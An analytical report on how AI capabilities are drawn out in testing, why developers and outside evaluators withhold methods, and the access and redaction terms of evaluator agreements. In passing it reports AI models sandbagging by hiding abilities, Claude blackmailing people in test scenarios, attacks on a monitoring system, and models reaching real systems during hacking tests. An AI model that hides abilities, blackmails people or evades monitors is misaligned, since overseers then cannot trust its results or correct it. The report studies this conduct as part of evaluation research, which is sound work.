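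The survey by Davidson and colleagues included no new experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers mostly publish techniques that work, so the typical technique probably helps less than those surveyed. All of these techniques were public, so the survey shows how much methods can differ, but not that private ones are better.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) developed the password approach that the later sandbagging experiments used. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small even then, to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

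For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning never made the model as good at explaining code errors as it was with the password. Poor examples led to worse results, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and the results are probably reliable for these small models. However, the researchers warn that fine-tuning may work less well on models that outperform the people writing the examples.

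### Better technique or better access

An evaluator can find more because it has a better technique or because it has better access to the model. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator test the same model on the 48 hospital programs. With invented numbers, the model might solve this many:

| | Can only send prompts | Can also fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Public technique | 20 | 30 |
| Developer's private technique | 22 | 34 |

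The outsider, using a public technique without fine-tuning, reports 20 programs, while the developer, using a private technique with fine-tuning, finds 34. Fine-tuning access alone accounts for 10 of the 14 extra programs, so most of the gap does not come from a better technique. Publishing the private technique would raise the outsider's score only to 22, whereas fine-tuning access would raise it to 30. Adverse selection of methods concerns the difference between techniques with the same access, which here is 2 programs without fine-tuning and 4 with it.

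METR (2024) comes close to a real example. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, from fixing servers to answering research questions. With a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time (±2 points), and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded 30% of the time (±6). METR then added better tools and a trained model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

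OpenAI's further training therefore improved performance about three times as much as METR's techniques did. METR couldn't have matched it, because OpenAI offered outsiders only a limited form of fine-tuning. The comparison probably exaggerates OpenAI's advantage somewhat, since METR spent just a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model. METR's 8-point gain may also have been real. If two setups truly succeeded 30% and 38% of the time, an evaluator testing them on separate sets of tasks would need about 550 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR used the same tasks for both setups, which makes a difference easier to detect, but 195 is still a small number.

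Deeper access can also reveal behaviour that repeated prompting misses, as Charnock and colleagues explain. Suppose a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token can calculate the chance of that answer directly. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can look for abilities that never appear in its answers.

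Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to see the model's written reasoning, because it can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it. They didn't measure the benefit, and nobody else seems to have tested how many more abilities evaluators find when they can read the reasoning. Reading it probably wouldn't have helped in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, because the models were directly trained to hide abilities and didn't need to reason about doing so.

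Usage limits make short testing periods worse. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks. Five attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens. To finish in five days, a tester would need to average about 2.5 million tokens a minute. Many attempts would end early, but a tester with a slow connection would still have to lower the token limit per attempt, and could miss abilities it knows how to find.

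Some techniques depend on being able to train the model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit Claude. They can't tell from their data whether this already gives Anthropic an advantage. If it does, outsiders couldn't reproduce the whole advantage from a published scaffold, because they can't retrain Claude to match it.

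### How quickly outsiders catch up

Petrov and Volkov describe a hacking benchmark on which earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. They and two colleagues reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. That is fast, but the result they beat was public. Matching a private method that outsiders know nothing about might take much longer.

AISI's trends report compares success rates on a software benchmark using a minimal scaffold and the best scaffold from outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40%. By October 2025, the gap seemed to be closing. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders hadn't yet caught up with the newest models. Again, both scaffolds were public. AISI also reports that open models trail closed ones by four to eight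 months, but a gap between models is little evidence about evaluation methods.

No study seems to measure how long public methods take to match private ones. Such a study would have to record a private method's score on a model, then track public methods' scores on the same model over time.

Outsiders don't always seem to be behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had found. The earlier testers may have had better access, but they evidently didn't make full use of it.

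The contests that Petrov and Volkov describe also give a little evidence about who chooses to show their methods. They invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to welcome the publicity. None took part, perhaps because they already had customers and didn't need to prove anything in public. Their agents might have been better than anything that competed. But one startup that hadn't been invited asked to join, and its agent finished ahead of every other AI entry in both contests. The agent's makers have described its design in a public paper.

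## What developers publish about their methods and what they hold back

Developers describe their safety tests mostly in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. The parts of a test that a company is willing to describe there give some idea of why it leaves out the rest, but a system card can't show how strong an unpublished method is.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

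*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Of the questions, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. These models are now several generations old.

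Seven companies answered the questions themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two people independently scored each answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A high score therefore partly reflects how seriously a company took the exercise.

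The average Index score was 41 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Some of this fall probably comes from changes to the Index. Only nine questions stayed the same, some of the others became stricter, and the four companies that joined for the first time all scored below average. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

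On average, companies earned 32% of the available points for risks and 37% for mitigations, the measures that reduce those risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% for risks and 80% for mitigations, while Google earned 20% and 40%. The table shows how many of the 13 companies published test results and how many published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

| | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
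|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Published code and prompts | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Code and prompts are the closest thing in the Index to a published method. IBM was the only company that released them for its risk tests, which lets outsiders repeat those tests. Its Granite models are small and cheap compared with those of OpenAI or Anthropic (IBM put the total cost of one at $10 million), so few people worry about them.

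The three highest scorers, including IBM, all sell to businesses, and perhaps business customers just ask for more documentation. That is a simpler explanation than adverse selection across companies, which could look like this too but doesn't fit the bottom of the ranking very well. The lowest scorers include Midjourney, an image company with few dangerous capabilities to hide.

The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, their reward for openness stops growing at some point, and, as in the earlier threshold example, this can lead holders to keep their best methods private. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies publish capability results because they help sell models, whereas risk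 results could invite lawsuits.

The Index measures only whether information is public. A company gets a point for releasing the code of a weak test but none for describing a strong test without its code, so the Index can't show whether the published tests are weaker than the private ones.

### Biology tests in late 2026

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that their models did well on tests of dangerous capabilities without explaining why they still considered the models safe. He also thought the companies did too little to draw out the models' full abilities during testing, and shared too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests had missed. Some models had no published report, and OpenAI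 declined to release one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune.

Companies shared some details at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits OpenAI with comparing its model's scores to those of human experts and with describing its elicitation setup for biology, such as running the model at maximum verbosity. Both help readers interpret the scores, but the verbosity setting, which controls answer length, is a very small part of an elicitation method.

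By November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models past a first danger threshold in biology and had to decide whether they had reached the next one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The next level is "Critical". Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its second, CB-2, concerns new ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

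Part of Anthropic's evidence came from an exercise in which teams worked on research problems with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

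Teams also had serious trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic says wasn't necessarily a sign of weak capability, so the feasibility scores may be too low. Anthropic didn't have to disclose this, and outsiders could hardly have guessed it.

OpenAI tried several new tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of them at length. One test, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

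In another test, two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI published their verdict that the model struggled to turn known concepts into new threats, but withheld the specific findings because they might help someone do harm. The reason is good, but readers can't check the verdict. The experts also used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. Their result is therefore some evidence of what a beginner might get out of the model, but much weaker evidence of what a skilled and persistent person might.

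SecureBio, a nonprofit outside evaluator, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and finished on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

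| | OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Outlines of the tasks; sensitive findings withheld | Outlines of the scenarios | Names and descriptions of the tests |
| Elicitation | Minimal prompts and no safeguards, in the expert test | People working with the model | Versions with and without safeguards; detailed methods in a technical report |
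| Effort | Two experts, in the expert test | 16 participants per scenario | Under three weeks; at least ten runs of the virology test |
| Threshold for concern | None yet for the laboratory simulation | In words | Comparison with human experts |

The reasoning is easier to follow than in the reports Stein-Perlman criticised. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Readers can disagree with that argument, which they couldn't do with a bare score.

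The thresholds are still vague, however. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to its policy. Google has an additional "alert threshold" meant to give early warning, and the Future of Life Institute recorded Google's model as still below it in November 2025.

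A developer that doesn't publish a threshold may not have one. OpenAI's statement about the laboratory simulation suggests that the company hasn't worked out what result would be worrying. The ability to design a new weapon may also be too complicated to reduce to one number. In these cases, more disclosure would only confirm that the developer is relying on judgment.

SecureBio's most useful finding was that an early version of the model, tested with OpenAI's separate filters for biological content turned off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models tested this way had refused all such requests, and so did the new version that OpenAI then supplied. Either OpenAI knew about the problem and hadn't fixed it yet, or its private tests missed something that an outsider's method found.

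### The argument that companies hoard safety research

Some people in AI safety suspect that developers know much more than they publish. They argue that safety can be a selling point, and that publishing a good technique gives this advantage to competitors. Publishing a problem can also bring bad press or regulation. Developers presumably have even more reason to withhold elicitation techniques, because these are valuable in products.

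The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. Anthropic researchers have informally described a freer policy, under which they can generally publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

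Self-driving car companies are similarly reluctant to share crash data. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) investigated why and found that the companies partly regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Safety may be a stronger selling point for cars than for AI, though, because passengers directly bear the risk of a crash.

One of the better replies to the argument that developers will hoard safety methods is that they gain little by keeping techniques for reducing catastrophic risk to themselves. A global catastrophe caused by an AI system would harm people whether or not they were customers of the company that built it, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a supplier with a lower risk of catastrophe. The usual response is that ordinary and catastrophic failures overlap. For example, an AI agent that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes costs the customer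 money and may also be a sign of something much worse.

The disagreement is about how large this overlap is. It's probably very large for elicitation, since a technique that helps a model find security flaws should often help it write better software too, but it may be quite small for a test of whether a model would sabotage its overseers in some rare situation.

A more mundane explanation is that writing papers takes time, and much unpublished work consists of small improvements nobody thought worth writing up. This may explain most of what goes unpublished. If so, unpublished methods would be weaker on average than published ones, which is the opposite of adverse selection. Companies do cite lack of time. One that declined to take part in the Transparency Index told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy.

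Others point out that companies can suffer for being open. When Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in test scenarios, many news stories treated this as a scandal about Claude, although Anthropic was unusual in publishing such research. Such coverage gives companies a reason to hide embarrassing results, but little reason to hide a method unless other people could use it to produce more of them.

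Companies could also share techniques with each other without publishing them, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. Information already spreads informally between companies in the same city. Sharing techniques privately would help safety and avoid a lot of duplicated work, but the public would still have only the weaker methods.

### Tools that anyone can use

Developers and governments have also released complete evaluation tools for free. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, which sends tasks to a model, gives the model tools, scores its answers and records what happened. An evaluator with a new idea for a test no longer has to build this software first.

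Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and one AI model plays the user and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the model under test. Another model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Two months later, Anthropic released Bloom, which measures how often a single behaviour occurs and how severe it is. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to test for it.

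Petri and Bloom are fully published methods, because a competent outsider can download and run them. Before Petri's release, Anthropic had used versions of it in its own assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the AI Security Institute had used it too. This suggests that Anthropic does not publish only its weak methods.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on the other's public models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each published criticisms of the other's models that August. Each company sent its prompts to its competitor's servers, so unless their agreement stopped the competitor from reading them, neither can have considered its prompts a very valuable secret.

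This is strong evidence that developers don't hide all their best work, but it mostly concerns how models behave. The tools are less useful for deciding whether a model is too capable in biology or hacking. Petri and Bloom weren't designed for that. Inspect can run such tests, but it lacks the private know-how that would raise a model's score from 4 to 20 in the hospital example.

For dangerous capabilities, developers tend to publish only the names and outlines of their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, names eight biology tests, from laboratory troubleshooting to predicting how a coronavirus enters cells. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests used to assess High capability, tests used to assess Critical capability, and tests included only for information, so readers can at least see which were meant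 to influence the decision.

Commercial incentives would produce this pattern, but a company that cared only about preventing misuse would do the same. It would readily publish a test for flattery but be much more careful with one for virology.

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that it relies on the public version of its tools, even for testing behaviour. Mowshowitz notes that it still ran an automated behavioural audit on Mythos 5.2. If that audit used the public software with much better scenarios, the scenarios would be the valuable part. A developer could show whether its internal version is better by running both versions on the same model and publishing how many problems each found.

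### Three motives for secrecy

Developers may keep a method private to protect a commercial advantage, prevent misuse or keep a test valid. Reports often omit the same details whichever reason applies, but what a company should be willing to share, and with whom, depends on the reason.

| Motive | What the company should withhold | What it should be willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Anything that would improve a rival's product, even if harmless | Old methods, once rivals have something as good |
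| Preventing misuse | Dangerous details, even if they are old or commercially useless | The same details, in private, with vetted testers and rival developers |
| Keeping tests valid | Questions and answers still in use | The procedure, sample questions and retired questions |

The commercial motive for secrecy is easier to see when the methods are harmless. The Transparency Index found that 12 companies published results for their models' capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts. Fear of misuse can't explain much of that gap, since most of these tests measure ordinary skills such as mathematics. The need to keep tests valid can't explain much of it either, because a company can publish its prompts and still hold back the questions. The remaining explanations are commercial advantage and neglect. Neglect is quite plausible, because cleaning up code for strangers is tedious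 and brings little reward.

Developers may keep evaluation methods private to prevent misuse or to protect a commercial advantage, and their willingness to share them privately with competitors would help show which. A developer worried only about misuse should want rivals to have its best biology tests, because an undetected danger in a rival's model is just as bad as one in its own. A developer worried about its commercial position would refuse, or would share the test questions but keep the elicitation technique. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore evidence against a commercial motive for withholding alignment tests. A similar exchange of elicitation techniques for biology or hacking would be much more informative.

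OpenAI says that nobody outside the testing group received the details of the expert test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Preventing misuse is a good explanation, since dangerous biological ideas obviously need protecting. But the published verdict also favored OpenAI. Readers could be more confident that safety was the reason if OpenAI also published bad verdicts and withheld details just as often after them.

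Companies can also outline sensitive work without revealing much. In the Index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing other things. Wan and colleagues think disclosing this much does little or no harm to security. A developer that refused even to name its biology tests would therefore need a reason other than security.

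OpenAI's Bio-Probe is a fairly clear case of secrecy that keeps a test valid. The model has to predict whether an experiment supported a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics haven't yet published, so the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. OpenAI does describe the procedure, and loses nothing by doing so.

Bio-Probe also shows that a private test isn't necessarily a statistically powerful one. Suppose each of the 21 results came with one hypothesis that was equally likely to be right or wrong. A model that guessed would get 10 or 11 right on average. A model would need at least 15 right for anyone to be reasonably confident that it was doing better than chance, so a weaker but useful ability could easily go unnoticed.

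The timing of publication would also help show why a company withheld something. A company would probably publish test questions after retiring them and commercially valuable techniques after rivals had caught up, but keep dangerous details private for as long as they were dangerous. Outsiders would need to know when the company developed each method and when it stopped using it to check this, and system cards rarely include those dates.

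## What contracts and redactions show about outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may keep a method private because it sells the method or because its contract with a developer forbids publication. Contractors have both reasons, while nonprofits mostly have only the second. Contractual restrictions became more important for nonprofits in 2026, when developers began to show some of them far more confidential information.

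### What a contractor has to sell

A private test set earns money each time a developer uses it. Suppose a contractor spends $300,000 writing one and charges $50,000 to run it on a new model (the numbers are invented). Three developers that each release four models a year would then pay $600,000 a year. If the contractor published the questions, they could soon end up in training data and make the scores worthless. The contractor would lose much less by publishing only the procedure. A client might use it to build its own version and stop paying $200,000 a year, but one new client of the same size would replace that income.

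Expert red-teaming is closer to consulting, because the client pays for people who keep finding new attacks. An attack loses most of its value once the developer patches it, so a red-teaming firm can publish patched attacks as advertising.

Contractors also want developers to hire them again. A developer that wants to find problems before its customers do should hire the toughest tester available, but one that wants a reassuring paragraph for a system card may prefer an easier tester. A contractor that does both kinds of work could use its best methods in confidential reports and weaker ones in public reports. Published evaluations would then be weaker than private ones even if the contractor didn't care about trade secrets. This is only a possibility, since nobody seems to have compared a contractor's confidential and public work on the same model.

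Bansal and Maini (2024) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that companies such as Scale AI, which test models on private data, have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith. Keeping the questions private also makes such biases harder for outsiders to notice.

### Publishing and selling at the same time

Many evaluators publish some of their work and sell or withhold the rest. Irregular published its study of token limits with the AI Security Institute but kept the hacking tasks private. The study may attract clients, and Irregular can still sell its tests. SecureBio describes its biology tests without publishing the questions.

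METR is closer to a pure publisher. Months before it reported its attacks on OpenAI's monitoring system, it published a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which it also found new vulnerabilities. It has also bought test material, offering rewards in December 2023 for ideas, specifications and working versions of difficult tasks for AI agents.

A developer can fund tests without keeping them secret. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to build tests of advanced capabilities and said it wanted to improve the whole field, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. In May 2026 it gave Petri, its tool for auditing models' behaviour, to a new nonprofit, Meridian Labs. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* reports that an add-on lets the tool test a model with the instructions and software that surround it in a real product. A developer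 that uses the add-on can still keep those instructions private.

Outsiders know much less about other suppliers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all the tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While preparing material for METR, it noticed transcripts it had missed, which led to the fourth case. The partner's contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who owns the tests, whether other developers bought them, or whether the partner was free to publish its methods.

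### Promises of independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this pledge and rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such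 ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one developer might carry its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

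A third person told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Elicitation methods are an example of this overlap, because they are also valuable in products. If the overlap is large, a developer can sincerely promise not to suppress bad news and still remove much of the evidence for it.

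Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this account didn't apply to all its work with evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting sign-off on entire reports. By its account, what it normally takes out is confidential detail, and evaluators are free to tell readers about any large cuts.

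Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters and already in use, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. This is surprisingly permissive compared with the rest of the account. The contract could contain exceptions, so it is hard to know how much it allows without seeing the wording.

### Anthropic's terms for old and new partners

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that the company has supplied hardware and workspace.

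Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help people who want to do harm, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to study this information in private and then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. That can work well, but the public has to trust the evaluator whenever the evidence stays private.

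Anthropic gives new evaluators less freedom than established ones. It told Reuters that its established partners choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. A new firm could misread a model's behaviour or accidentally reveal a dangerous detail, but a company can correct such mistakes by commenting on a draft. The right to approve reports also lets the company block one, and the public might never learn that the report existed.

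The new partners presumably include Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead its work with Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Like OpenAI, it says that no standards exist yet for the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better.

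Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic's fees alone may not make it dependent. A small contractor that got half its income from one developer would find it much harder to insist on publishing an awkward method or finding.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and may talk to the researchers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Some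 former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

A team of six at Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will check four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include its methods and the questions it couldn't assess.

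OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. These protections are useful, but if a document is both confidential and embarrassing, people could easily disagree about why OpenAI wanted it redacted.

Under an extra condition for interviews, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor often misses a certain kind of sabotage. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can still test the monitor and publish the result. But if the engineer describes an experiment that OpenAI has since deleted, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule prevents casual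 remarks from becoming official findings, but it also makes the least documented problems the hardest to publish.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, it can set its own priorities and repeatedly improve its searches and elicitation experiments. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring.

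Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has a different role. It will use its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If so, Goodfire is probably not desperate for OpenAI's approval. But its platform is a commercial product, so it has more reason than METR to keep the details private.

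Transluce, the fourth evaluator, is a nonprofit that develops tools for understanding AI systems. It publishes much of its research, so its work at OpenAI could eventually show whether an evaluator that prefers openness can publish new techniques after working under a confidentiality agreement.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how redaction rights work in practice. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. It started work in August, before Anthropic announced the employee-like access.

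According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

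*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. It did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so its assessment depended heavily on Anthropic's records.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic uses its own version.

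| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models and statistical assumptions, which is why the other analyses produce a wider range. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

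METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speedup, but is quite unsure, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A researcher may write code for an experiment much faster and still have to wait days for the result.

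The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. The published index figures can't settle whether it has, because the interval extends well below and above 2.

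### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

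Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster.

This argument is reasonable, and it combines commercial and safety motives that are hard to separate. A competitor that learns how to improve its algorithms costs Anthropic money, but may also speed up a dangerous race. Anthropic did allow METR to publish the estimate of roughly double speed, from which rivals can already infer that it is making rapid progress. In Ding's model, that news alone could make a rival accelerate. The redactions therefore seem to conceal Anthropic's know-how more than the fact that it is ahead.

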